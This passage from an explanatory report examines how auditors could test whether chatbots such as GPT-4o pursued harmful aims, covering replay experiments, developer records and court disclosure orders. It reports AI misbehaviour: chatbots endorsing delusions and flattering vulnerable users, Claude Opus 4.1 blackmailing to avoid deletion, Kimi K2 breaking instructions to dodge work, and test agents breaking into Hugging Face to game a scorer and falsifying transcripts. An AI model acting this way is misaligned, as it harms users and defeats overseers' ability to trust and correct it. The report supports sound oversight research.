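| What the chatbot did | All messages in the logs | Original replies in the chosen stretches | GPT-4o's new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 85.4% | 36.7% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
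| Claimed a closer bond than other people had | 7.7% | 50.6% | 13.4% |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | 22.4% | 5.7% |

In every row, the rate for the new replies lies between the average for the logs and the rate in the chosen stretches, as expected if selection had inflated the original rates. Different models labelled the messages in the two studies, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. The last two behaviours come closest to goal-directed influence, and GPT-4o showed them about a quarter as often as the original replies did. This difference may be only weak evidence about hidden inputs, because choosing stretches for a behaviour inflates its rate more when the behaviour is rare.

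Selection should also have raised the rate of good behaviour in the stretches that the researchers chose because they contained it. In stretches chosen because the original chatbot had discouraged violence, the rate of discouraging violence fell from 19.1% in the original replies to 7.2% in the new ones. The rate of discouraging self-harm stayed about the same, at 28.0% in the original replies and 30.0% in the new ones. These figures come from only a few users, but the drop in discouraging violence shows that the new replies were not milder in every respect.

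### The other possible causes

In their online summary, Moore and colleagues say they expected a drop because they had chosen harmful conversations. They suggest that missing system prompts, missing memory or a different model snapshot may explain the rest of the drop. The published results give some idea of how each might have contributed.

The new replies came from a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, but many of the original conversations took place in 2025, after OpenAI had updated the model several times. If those updates made it more flattering, the older snapshot would look milder. The comparison also mixes models, because only 64% of the original replies are labeled as coming from GPT-4o, and the model that wrote another 26% is unknown.

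Leaving out the system prompt could have made the new replies better or worse. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse without the website's additions. If the same was true of the original conversations, leaving out the prompt would have made the new replies worse, and the other causes would have to account for more than the whole drop. But Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in October 2025, and OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's instructions by then.

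The missing memory probably made the new replies milder, since a model given notes about a shared delusion would be more likely to continue it. Nobody has measured this effect in the conversations, because neither research team could include memory.

Earlier messages were missing too, and here *DelusionEval* offers some evidence. The researchers added up to 400 earlier messages to the context and tested GPT-5.4 again. With 350 more messages, its failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. (The paper's abstract does not name the model, but 30.0% is GPT-5.4's failure rate in the main test. GPT-4o's was 70.0%.)

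That rise may not come entirely from the added messages. The 30.0% rate covers all the self-harm stretches, while the 41.1% rate covers only those with at least 350 messages before them. Conversations that long may have been harder to begin with. The stretches also came from only six users.

A separate analysis, which accounted for how often the chatbot had shown a behaviour earlier in the context, found that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. At that rate, about 900 messages would have to be missing to explain the whole 36-point drop for GPT-4o. Some of the conversations were long enough for that, but the estimate comes from a different model, and the researchers had chosen stretches that made sense without much of the earlier conversation.

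Even the privacy measures may have affected the replies. The researchers replaced names with invented ones, often full names, and warn that these might have hinted to a model that it was being tested. The invented names may also have made a conversation look like fiction. When a user wrote that she wanted to travel the world telling people how her AI had come into being, part of Qwen3.5-397B's hidden reasoning treated the exchange as an established piece of fiction and the prompt as a request to play "Jason Ford". The model decided not to claim to be "sentient in a scientific sense", then replied that this was the mission it was born for.

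The user would have seen only the declaration, while the reasoning clearly suggests that the model was completing a role-play. But the researchers presumably inserted the name Jason Ford, and a full name like that may have made the conversation look more like a story. The original chatbot received different names and may not have treated the conversation as fiction.

### Why no fixed correction works

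An auditor can't use a single factor to correct for the difference between replays and the product, because the factor varies. For delusion reinforcement, the results of Kirgis and colleagues imply multiplying GPT-4o's API score by 0.54 to get the website's score, but GPT-5's by 1.04. In *DelusionEval*, the delusional rate in GPT-4o's new replies would have to be multiplied by 1.71 to match the rate in the original transcripts.

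These factors differ in direction because the studies compared different things. Kirgis and colleagues held new conversations through both routes in the same period, using the same opening messages, and did not select the worst ones. *DelusionEval* compared conversations that the researchers had chosen for their harmful content with an older snapshot run without the product's hidden inputs. A factor would also go out of date quickly, since one that an auditor calculated for GPT-5 in August 2025 would have been useless by October.

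This uncertainty can change an auditor's conclusion. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot persisted after 40 in 100 objections if it aimed to isolate the user, and after 4 in 100 if it was only sycophantic. Suppose an auditor replays a conversation through the API and finds persistence after 10 in 100 objections. Multiplying by 0.54 gives about 5, which looks like sycophancy, while multiplying by 1.71 gives about 17, which fits neither explanation well. The auditor has no good reason to prefer one factor over the other.

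Replays without the hidden inputs can still be informative when they reproduce the original behaviour. If a chatbot still attacks a user's brother without the original system prompt or any memory, the attacks didn't depend on those inputs, and the cause is more likely to be in the weights or the visible conversation. If the attacks stop, the result is harder to interpret. A saved note or an instruction may have caused them, but the replay may also have used a different snapshot of the model, or the original attack may have been an unlikely reply that someone noticed because it was striking.

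## Which records developers would have to release

An auditor who replays a conversation through an API has to guess which system prompt, memory and model snapshot produced the original replies. The developer could replace those guesses with records, if it kept them. In most of the published cases the developer is OpenAI, which could release any such records voluntarily or under a court order.

### The records and whether they still exist

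In the table, "known" means the developer has said it has the record, or it has appeared in an export, a lawsuit or an investigation. "Likely" means a company could hardly run or test the product without the record. "Unknown" means neither applies.

| Record | Criterion it would test | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation tree, with times | 2 (means change after resistance) | Known for chats the user has not deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted ones after about 30 days |
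| Exact context of every reply | 1 (same end across unrelated conversations), 3 and 5 (source of the end) | Unknown |
| Snapshot, settings and test group | 3 (behaviour depends on serving the end) | Likely |
| Hidden reasoning | 4 (concealment) | Known for some of OpenAI's internal tests, unknown for consumer chats. GPT-4o wrote none |
| Classifier scores and model-switching decisions | 2 | Likely for scores, unknown for switching |
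| Training objectives and user-feedback data | 3, and the choice of which end to test | Likely |
| Archived weights | 3, and every other test that needs a replay | Known for Anthropic's public models and some versions of GPT-4o, unknown for others |
| Random sample of comparable users | 1 and 3 | Known: the conversations exist, but someone has to draw the sample |

A replay depends most on the exact context, which the product assembles for one reply and may then discard. OpenAI could perhaps rebuild it from old system prompts and a dated history of the user's saved memories. The passages that software picked from past chats are harder to recover, because the same software would now search a longer history and might pick different ones. Web pages the chatbot looked up may also have changed.

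*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about finding out why a model did something alarming, sets a similar minimum for coding agents: the whole message history and a copy of the files. These may still not be enough to replay what happened if the model used live external services.

The snapshot record has to identify the exact weights, not just the model's name, because Kirgis and colleagues saw one endpoint's behaviour reverse within two months while its name stayed the same. Companies probably have records of which users were in each test group, because they can't compare two versions without knowing who had which.

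Classifier scores and model-switching decisions would show whether a suddenly careful reply came from a different model. An auditor could also use them to check whether the chatbot treated people differently after the software rated them as vulnerable.

Besides testing for concealment, auditors can use hidden reasoning to find motives they hadn't thought of, which is why the post on warning shots treats it as the starting point of an investigation. For GPT-4o, they have to look elsewhere, and the obvious place is its training records. Auditors can't use these records to prove that a chatbot had an aim, but they can use them to find possible aims to test for. OpenAI has said that it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, so one possible aim is to win users' approval. If the company also chose between versions by how often people came back, another would be to keep people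 using the chatbot longer.

In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a set of questions for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, one of them is whether the misbehaviour originated in particular training runs.

The sample of comparable users has to be large. If ChatGPT singled out only 2% of its users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, a random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including none of them. A sample of 2,500 would include about 50. The auditor should also set the rule for drawing the sample, since a developer could pick harmless logs.

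### Whether GPT-4o still exists

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the removal two weeks earlier, when only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company said that nothing would change in the API for the time being. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, updated after 11 March, says the model will remain available in the API.

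OpenAI therefore still had some of GPT-4o's weights after the withdrawal, but they may not be the ones needed to replay users' conversations. The snapshot that Moore and colleagues used for their replays dates from November 2024, while ChatGPT users talked to a series of updated versions in 2025. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it has archived those versions. The most important may be the flattering update of April 2025, which the company had good reason to study but perhaps also some reason not to keep.

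Anthropic has promised more clearly to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this "a small and low-cost first step", so cost is unlikely to stop a company of OpenAI's size from doing the same. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 was the first model to go through its full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. The process includes an interview with the model, which would be weak evidence of any aim for the same reasons as ChatGPT's confessions.

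### The replay experiment

With the original weights and context, an auditor could run the experiment that comes closest to settling whether the model was pursuing a goal. For example, ChatGPT advised users to contact reporters, and their emails filled Kashmir Hill's inbox. If a user replied that he wanted to keep his discovery private, and ChatGPT again urged him to write to a newspaper, the suspected goal would be publicity.

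The auditor first writes down that end, what will count as urging, and which turns to replay. A sensible rule would be to replay every turn at which the user refused, because choosing the most striking replies would bring back selection bias. The auditor then restores the snapshot, the settings and the context, and samples the reply a few hundred times without changing anything. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues sampled each reply only once, which is enough for an average over many conversations but can't show what a model would usually have written at a particular turn. If the unchanged replay rarely produces urging, the original reply was a fluke or an input is still missing, and the auditor needs to find out which before continuing.

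If the urging comes back, the auditor changes one thing at a time. Raters who don't know which version they are reading then mark the new replies.

| Change | If ChatGPT pursues publicity | If it is sycophantic | If it is completing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory notes | It keeps urging | It urges less if the notes recorded a wish for fame | It urges less if the notes carried the character |
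| Remove the story frame, in which it is an awakened machine that the world must hear about | It keeps urging | It urges only as far as the user still seems to want it | It mostly stops |
| Make the user's refusal firmer | It keeps urging by other means | It gives way | It does what the character would do |
| Give it a tool for emailing reporters itself | It uses the tool and urges the user less | It leaves the tool alone, because the user refused | It uses the tool only if the character would |

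With the email tool, the chatbot could achieve the end without the user. This is the most informative change, because a chatbot that is only flattering the user has no reason to act without the user's knowledge. (The tool would be a dummy, so no email would reach a real reporter.) However, the test needs a control. A chatbot may use an email tool merely because it is there, just as the model tested by Arghal and colleagues sometimes picked up a useless key. In another version, the auditor could offer a tool for emailing the user's landlord and count only a clear preference for emailing reporters.

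To rule out role-play, the auditor should combine the changes by removing the story frame and having the user oppose emailing reporters. If ChatGPT still emails them, the story isn't the reason. If it emails them against the user's wishes only when the story is included, the aim belongs to the character it is playing.

Cutting text out of a conversation may change the model's replies for reasons unrelated to the missing words, either because it leaves an unusual gap or because it shortens the context. It is better to replace a memory note with a neutral one of the same length. The auditor should also test an irrelevant edit to see how much any edit changes the replies.

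A single new reply also can't show how ChatGPT would have handled a second refusal, because the user's later recorded messages no longer fit the conversation. To test whether ChatGPT changes its means over several turns, the auditor would have to script the later refusals, and scripted messages are a poor substitute for what a frightened or elated person would write.

Researchers have already used this method on simpler behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check and a small file to a software project, but the project's many old errors blocked the change. The investigators varied the number of errors. In 13% of runs the model broke its instructions to get around them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is what they would expect if it was avoiding work. If it knew that the developer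 would disapprove, it should also have steered reviewers away from its shortcut when it had the chance, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of anything worse. They add that the lack of a cover-up is weak evidence because the model may have recognised the test.

The post also lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. It did this in 86% of runs, but the rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line of the prompt telling it to think about what the situation implied for its goals. Someone who read only the blackmail would have seen self-preservation, even though most of the blackmail depended on that line.

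### How many replays it takes

The number of replays depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. To compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version of the conversation needs about *n* replays:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real one. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without 350 extra messages and 41.1% of the time with them. For those rates, *n* is about 290 replays per version. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 80, and telling 30% from 35% takes about 1,370.

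Testing several changes raises the risk of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. An auditor can reduce that chance to about 5% by using a 1% level for each test, but this raises the required sample size from 290 to about 430.

The formula assumes that the replays are independent. Replays of one turn with a fixed context meet that assumption, so 290 per version are enough for a claim about one reply to one user. A claim about how ChatGPT treats people in general also depends on how much people differ. If each user supplies *m* replays, the auditor needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many replays in total, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between users. With ten replays per user and a ρ of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many, or about 550 replays per version from 55 users.

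On the same assumptions, the six users whose self-harm conversations appear in *DelusionEval* could never be enough. However often an auditor replayed those conversations, the results would provide no more information than 60 independent replays. Using the same users in every version helps because each user serves as their own comparison, but a change may still affect some users more than others.

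### What access to the weights adds

An auditor can run replays without access to the weights, as long as the developer runs the right snapshot. Direct access makes two more things possible.

An auditor can calculate how probable the original reply was under each candidate snapshot, token by token, instead of sampling new replies. This can reveal which snapshot produced it. Suppose that a reply has 200 tokens and one snapshot gives every token a probability 5% higher than another does. The whole reply is then about 17,000 times as probable under the first. The auditor can also compare the reply's probability with and without a memory note in the context, which would help to check a context that the developer had to rebuild. The method can't identify the right snapshot if it isn't among the candidates.

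The other is to search the model's internal activity for the aim itself. By 2026 researchers could do this for small, well-defined things, such as the planned moves in Arghal and colleagues' grid or the single words in Lindsey's experiments. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for and could check the answer, but nobody knows what an aim to isolate a teenager would look like inside GPT-4o.

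An auditor could train one copy of the model to isolate users and another only to flatter them, find a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two, and look for that pattern in the original snapshot during the original conversation. Finding the pattern wouldn't show that it caused the model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that one part of a model may drive a behaviour while another part represents a negative judgement of it, so a pattern for manipulation might appear because the conversation is about manipulation. The auditor would also have to suppress the pattern and see whether the attacks on the brother stopped.

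Even then, an aim that an auditor trained into a copy may look quite different from one that arose by accident in 2025. The post suggests first testing such methods by building two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and seeing whether investigators can tell which is which. It adds that most earlier work on models' internals dealt with a single step of computation or a single piece of reasoning, which is much shorter than a conversation that lasted three weeks.

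### What OpenAI showed outside investigators in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records to learn, among other things, why the agents did it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they received and what they could conclude. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety.

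They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and about $400,000 worth of access to one of its models for the analysis. They also questioned nine researchers. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. By comparison, six versions of a replay, with 290 samples each, would take about 220 million input tokens even if every sample filled GPT-4o's context, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a developer from allowing one.

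The choice of transcripts mattered here too. At first the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, which a simple search had selected because the agents had used the board. They substantially revised and expanded their report after each return visit.

To check how complete the records were, they also drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A family could run a similar check by searching a developer's log for 100 random messages from its own copy. If the log contained all 100, the family could be 95% confident that it was missing less than about 3% of the messages in the family's copy. Unlike a ChatGPT export, the agents' transcripts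 gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available.

To identify motives, the investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 showed an interest in how the test's scoring software worked, and this was the main motive for about 60. The agents had been trying to cheat on the test, and many wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to hide it from people. An outside body with access to the raw reasoning could therefore name a likely motive and give some evidence about concealment within days.

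Wijk and colleagues have serious reservations about these findings. They had no time to check the motive labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the labels, was also one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The agents had also falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small tests of falsification.

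The largest gap is that the investigators couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore report the reasons the agents wrote down, but couldn't test whether the agents would still pursue the attack without its supposed benefit. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and what the agents would have done in other circumstances. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with one another in some cases, which might explain why they carried out each other's requests. The investigators' scope didn't cover whether it did, but an auditor of the chatbot cases has to answer a similar question.

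### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

A full log contains private information about the user and about people who never agreed to talk to a chatbot, such as a brother, a mother or a woman the user is stalking. The usual remedy is to remove names and other identifying details. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used software to replace these details, and eight researchers then read the passages and corrected what it had missed. For an earlier study by Moore and colleagues, the Human Line Project removed the identifiers from some logs before sharing them.

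Disguising identifying details works for short passages. *DelusionEval* uses passages of about 20 messages, partly because its team couldn't reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, and the team won't release the longer versions. Even with his name changed, many people would recognise a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in May inventing mathematics with ChatGPT. Every altered detail also makes the context less exact, and the longer conversations that auditors most need are the hardest to disguise.

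For the replay experiment, developers would do better to keep the text unaltered and restrict who sees it. Auditors would work on the developer's computers, where the log, context and weights would stay, and could release only rates and short approved quotations. Users or their heirs could consent for the users' conversations.

A random sample is harder to release, because the users in it haven't agreed to share their conversations. The developer could have a model label the conversations and release only the counts, as Anthropic did with its tool Clio. The auditors would have to check the labeling by mixing in conversations whose correct labels they already knew. They would also need to read a few real conversations in confidence, or the public would again be relying on the developer's word.

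Developers can fairly object that system prompts, switching rules and training rewards are trade secrets. An auditor has to read them but seldom has to publish them. For example, an auditor can report that a hidden instruction caused a reply without quoting the instruction. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms, but the investigators could state at the top whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI did redact some details of how the main model was trained. Such details could be the most important evidence about a chatbot's aims, so an auditor should settle in advance which findings the company may not remove.

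The records could also help people do harm. Some logs contain instructions for suicide or ways around safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Examining the records on site reduces these risks. Outside bodies also have reason to prefer this, because attackers may target them. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

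In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could secure a dead user's deleted chats before the 30 days ran out, along with the snapshot and the memory notes. That would depend on terms that let evaluators read consumers' conversations, choose their own questions and publish answers the company dislikes.

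## What courts and regulators can order

If a developer won't release its records, a court or regulator may be able to force it to. Reports on these cases often confuse three kinds of court order. A preservation order stops a company from deleting records. A production order makes the company give records to the other side in a lawsuit, usually under a protective order that limits who may read them and for what purpose. An unsealing order lets the public read records that someone has already filed with the court. Adam Raine's transcripts, for example, have reached the court but are under seal.

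### Preserving deleted chats

The broadest preservation order, which made OpenAI keep deleted chats from May to September 2025, came from a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted their request for the order.

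Wang recounts in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025) that OpenAI had resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. District Judge Sidney Stein left Wang's order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

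Users with delusions or suicidal thoughts may also delete the chats that matter, so a family could make Stein's argument for preserving one person's accounts. That would burden OpenAI far less than keeping everyone's chats. But Wang's order covered output logs, which are not enough for a replay.

### Producing 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read the conversations. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only details such as the date remain searchable. To find every chat that mentioned a newspaper, it would have to decompress billions of them. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

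In October 2025, OpenAI and the news organisations disagreed about how much of the sample of 20 million conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations related to the news organisations' work. For the rest, it offered automatic classifications instead of the text. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this narrow sense, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

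Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges reasoned that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the news organisations' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT.

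The judges accepted that users had a real privacy interest but thought that the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order protected it well enough. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, and that nobody disputed the company's right to keep them. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of production.

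The sample of 20 million logs is a smaller share of OpenAI's total than some reports suggest. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 0.5%, and Anderson Kill puts it at 1%. But both judges used a total of "tens of billions" of logs, which would make the sample at most 0.2%.

The New York court's reasoning on relevance could help the families more than the sample could. OpenAI made unrelated conversations relevant by raising a defence that depended on how people use ChatGPT in general. In the *Raine* case, it argues that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times. His parents could reply that these defences depend on how ChatGPT treats other distressed teenagers, and ask for a random sample of those teenagers' conversations. A California state judge doesn't have to follow a federal court in New York, but could find its reasoning persuasive.

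A keyword selection would have let one side choose what the other could read, which is also the problem with complaints and court answers. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one party controls the search tools, the other can't check whether the results are complete.

Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". Moreno reports that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. There is no public sign of a ruling yet. If the news organisations are right, OpenAI would find it harder to tell a family that it can't search for similar conversations.

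### What the sample lacks

Twenty million conversations would give researchers the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. If ChatGPT endorsed a delusion in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations. Researchers could also use the millions of ordinary conversations to measure how often ChatGPT flatters people. But the protective order limits use of the sample to the copyright litigation, so the lawyers can't simply pass it to an auditor.

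The sample also wouldn't show whether ChatGPT pursued one goal with the same person over months, because it samples conversations, not users. The 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues had about 250 conversations each. If OpenAI had 20 billion logs and each was equally likely to be selected, a person with 250 conversations would have only about a 3% chance of having two or more in the sample. Even if two were included, removing the identifying details may have removed whatever linked them.

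The judges treated "conversations" as prompts and outputs, so the sample lacks most of the context. It also omits temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI has told its users that the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, which is before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering and before nearly all the published cases.

OpenAI objected that its software would not remove private details such as a user's finances or immigration status, which don't identify anyone by themselves. But auditors often need those details to explain a chatbot's reply.

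Courts can order a developer to produce more than its logs. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset in January 2025. That was also a copyright case, so the dispute was about which texts OpenAI had copied. An auditor investigating whether a chatbot has an aim would instead ask for records of what its training rewarded, which OpenAI would probably guard at least as closely as the dataset.

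### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting involved a dispute over whether to make Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations public. The conversations were already in the court file, and OpenAI wanted them to stay sealed. The government of British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in California. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports another 30 suits in September. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI didn't alert the police when it closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 because of violent content.

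In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is "more than tangentially related to the merits", according to the court's *Order re Motions to Seal* in an unrelated case. For other filings, such as those in a dispute over deadlines, "good cause" is enough. Records that one side gives the other but nobody files are normally not open to the public.

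Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had not met this standard. According to CityNews, she found the company's "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the media had already published many of the conversations. She also rejected OpenAI's three specific arguments.

OpenAI argued that publication might harm the investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Corley answered that no Canadian authority had asked for secrecy. Infobae reports that the RCMP knew about the request and took no position, while the province opposed it.

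OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the motions were filed.

The third argument could affect many other cases. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, restricts when companies may disclose the contents of their users' electronic communications. Global News quotes Corley's finding that OpenAI had "not shown" that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or to the second account that Van Rootselaar opened after OpenAI closed her first. A better argument could still succeed in another case, and Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford Law School, argues that the Act does cover chatbot prompts and replies.

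If a higher court agreed with Stanford CIS, relatives might find it harder to get logs. The Act allows disclosure with the user's consent, and the administrator of a dead user's estate may be able to give that consent. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate might therefore be able to consent to the release of his chats, but the estate of his mother, who never used ChatGPT, could not.

Corley allowed redactions of practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of a name in one paragraph of the province's complaint. She refused another redaction the plaintiffs had requested, reasoning that ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a struggling minor are "a central issue" in the cases. Her refusal is useful for an audit because it keeps the most disturbing replies, which most need explaining, in the public record.

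Reports differ on what becomes public when. Global News writes that "the documents" will be unsealed on 8 December, while CityNews writes that the judge ordered the chat logs released. Infobae gives the most detailed account. It reports that the parties had to file the complaints without most of their redactions by 8 December, but that for the exhibit containing the full logs, they had seven days to discuss redactions and another fourteen to file a joint motion. If that is right, longer excerpts would become public on 8 December, and the full logs around the end of the month at the earliest.

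The full logs would show what came before and after each quoted reply, perhaps across both accounts. Outsiders could find every objection Van Rootselaar made and read the chatbot's answer. But they could not replay the conversations exactly unless the exhibit also included the context and model snapshot.

Records about training may become public in the same way. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that in September 2026 a court unsealed parts of a filing in the copyright case. Those parts quoted OpenAI and Microsoft executives on how far chatbots replace journalism. The filing came from the news organisations, whose lawyers had chosen the quotations. If internal messages about engagement came out in the chatbot cases through a similar filing, they would also be excerpts chosen by one side.

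### The coordinated California cases

The largest group of chatbot lawsuits is *In re: ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco. The motion to group them, filed in November 2025, covered eight cases, and four more joined before the court coordinated them in February 2026. Five of the original eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion.

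Coordinating the cases could help an audit because one judge can issue a single order requiring OpenAI to produce the records common to all of them, such as system prompts and training objectives. It also brings a dozen users' logs before the same court, though only from cases that lawyers agreed to take. But there is no public sign of a trial date, a production order or a protective order since the court paused discovery disputes that February.

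IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits that Tech Justice Law filed with other firms in San Francisco in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. According to IT-Online, ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations about life and death. That is a claim about the fifth criterion, the source of the end, and the lawyers could support it by publishing the first conversation in which the subject came up, along with any notes ChatGPT had saved about him.

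### How settlements end disclosure

Many of these cases may never reach trial. In May 2025, a judge let Sewell Setzer's mother proceed with her claims of design defect and failure to warn against Character.AI. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case settled before the court ruled on the merits of those claims. The company had said that Setzer rewrote some of the character's replies himself. Because of the settlement, no jury would compare the original replies with the edited ones.

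When a case settles, discovery stops. The complaint and other public filings remain available, but protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy what it received from the other. The developer may also no longer be legally required to keep the records, unless other lawsuits still require them.

In a settlement, a family could ask for terms besides money, such as requiring OpenAI to archive the snapshot and context, or to let an independent auditor run a replay and publish the rates. But a company that settles partly to avoid publicity would resist such terms, and few families could afford to turn down a large payment over them.

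### Why a verdict may leave the question open

A trial wouldn't necessarily answer the question either. In California, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Plaintiffs also have to prove the defect caused the harm. In a failure-to-warn claim, they have to show that the company gave inadequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about. A company could be liable on either claim for a chatbot that flatters suicidal teenagers, whether or not the chatbot has an aim.

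A verdict for the plaintiffs is almost no evidence that a chatbot was trying to isolate its users. If plaintiffs would win 60% of cases in which the chatbot had that aim and 55% of those in which it was only sycophantic, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.09. A verdict for them would then raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that the chatbot had the aim from 10% to just under 11%.

In a 2026 social media trial, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor. The judge upheld the verdict in June because there was substantial evidence that "design features" of Instagram had harmed her, "regardless of any of the content", according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Lawyers in the chatbot cases also have good reason to focus on design, because free-speech law and the US law that shields websites from liability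 for their users' posts give companies stronger defences against claims about content.

OpenAI could also win without anyone examining a log, because product-liability law generally doesn't apply to services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review says the judge in the Setzer case decided that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Both are partly right, because the judge treated the app as a product to rule on an early motion, and the case ended before any final decision.

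Some of the claims do concern intent. Four of the coordinated cases rely on a California law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. Because OpenAI is the defendant, the court would probably look at what its employees knew and decided, rather than what ChatGPT was trying to do. Punitive damages likewise require malice, oppression or fraud by the company. A jury could find that OpenAI's managers knowingly took a terrible risk without learning why the model wrote what it did.

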